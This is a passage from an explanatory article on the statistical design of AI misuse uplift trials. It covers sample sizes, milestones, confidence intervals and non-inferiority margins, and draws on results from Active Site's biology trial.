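Realistic outcomes tend to be hard to achieve, so trials that use them are less able to detect uplift, as happened in Active Site's trial. The table shows how many people a trial needs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that AI doubles the success rate, at the usual significance threshold.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed in each arm |
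|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | about 80 |
| 5% | 10% | about 435 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |

Measuring intermediate milestones can recover some of the lost information. If 50 per cent of people without AI and 65 per cent of people with AI reach the middle of a task, about 170 people per arm are enough to detect the difference. The researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues also favour measuring progress on parts of a complex task.

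Active Site set a milestone for each of its four main tasks before the trial began.

| Task | Milestone, internet only | Milestone, with AI | Success, internet only | Success, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 65% | 75% | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 24% | 29% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 13% | 13% | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 9% | 18% | 7% | 10% |

None of the differences in milestones was statistically significant. Most of the milestones came late in the task, so few people reached them without also succeeding. In virus production, more people with AI met the standard for success than reached the milestone, which measured something else. The researchers later divided the task more finely, into 22 steps, which showed more clearly how far people had got.

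A milestone is itself a surrogate for completing the task. AI might help more people get partway through, but they might all then get stuck on a step it can't help with. Researchers should therefore choose milestones that people must pass to succeed, and check how many of those who pass them in each arm go on to finish.

### Reading the upper end of the interval

A high p-value is not evidence that AI has no effect, because small trials produce high p-values whether or not it has one. To decide whether a model is safe enough to release, it is more useful to ask how large the uplift could plausibly be. Suppose a regulator is willing to accept an uplift of up to five percentage points and reads the results of two trials:

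| | Measured uplift | 95% confidence interval | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger trial | 2 points | 0.2 to 3.8 | 0.03 |
| Smaller trial | 6 points | −7 to 19 | 0.36 |

The larger trial found a significant effect that is almost certainly within the limit. In the smaller trial, the effect was not significant, but the true uplift could be 15 points or more. A regulator who looked only at the p-values would worry about the larger trial, even though the smaller one gives more reason for concern.

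Active Site's main result was a risk ratio of 0.79, which would mean AI lowered the success rate, but the confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could also have more than doubled it.

### Ruling out an effect above a set margin

Medical researchers often need to show that a difference is small. A new antibiotic might require a shorter course than the standard one, and doctors would prescribe it if it cured almost as many patients. In a non-inferiority trial, the investigators decide beforehand how much lower the new drug's cure rate may be, for example five percentage points, and call this limit the margin. If the whole confidence interval for the difference lies on the acceptable side of the margin, they conclude that the new drug is not unacceptably worse.

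An uplift trial can apply the same rule to the upper end of its interval:

conclude that uplift is acceptably small only if the upper confidence limit < margin

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Amazon's rule counted uplift only if it was statistically significant and large, so an imprecise trial would usually favour release. In a non-inferiority test, an imprecise trial fails because its confidence interval is too wide to rule out a large uplift. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends that researchers state in the abstract whether a trial tests for superiority, non-inferiority or equivalence, which would tell readers where the burden lies. An equivalence test must also rule out a large effect in the other direction, but a developer worried about misuse doesn't need to rule out the possibility that AI hinders attackers.

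Such trials have to be large. If 5 per cent of people succeed in both arms and the margin is five points, a trial needs about 300 people per arm for an 80 per cent chance of passing. If AI adds two points, the trial needs about 980 per arm. The upper end of Active Site's interval was 6.9 points, so its result would have met a margin of seven points but not one of five. But 6.6 per cent of the internet arm succeeded, so a seven-point margin would allow AI to double the success rate.

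Researchers should therefore base the margin on the threat model, and set it before they know how many participants they can afford. The margin should also reflect how many people might attempt the attack and how much damage a successful one would do. A five-point rise might be tolerable for a minor cybercrime but not for an attack that could kill thousands.

Non-inferiority trials are also easier to pass when they are run carelessly, because most kinds of carelessness make the two arms more alike. This is especially dangerous in misuse research. The measured uplift shrinks if participants barely try, if those with AI ignore it, or if the control arm secretly uses it. Investigators in medicine often require both the intention-to-treat and per-protocol analyses to meet the margin. Since the per-protocol analysis drops participants, which can introduce bias in either direction, uplift researchers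 should also estimate the effect among those who take up access.

Researchers could add a third arm in which people have no AI but get help from a human expert. If even expert help makes no difference, the trial was probably too short, too hard or too badly run to detect uplift. In that case, a narrow confidence interval around zero for the AI's effect would not show that the model is safe.
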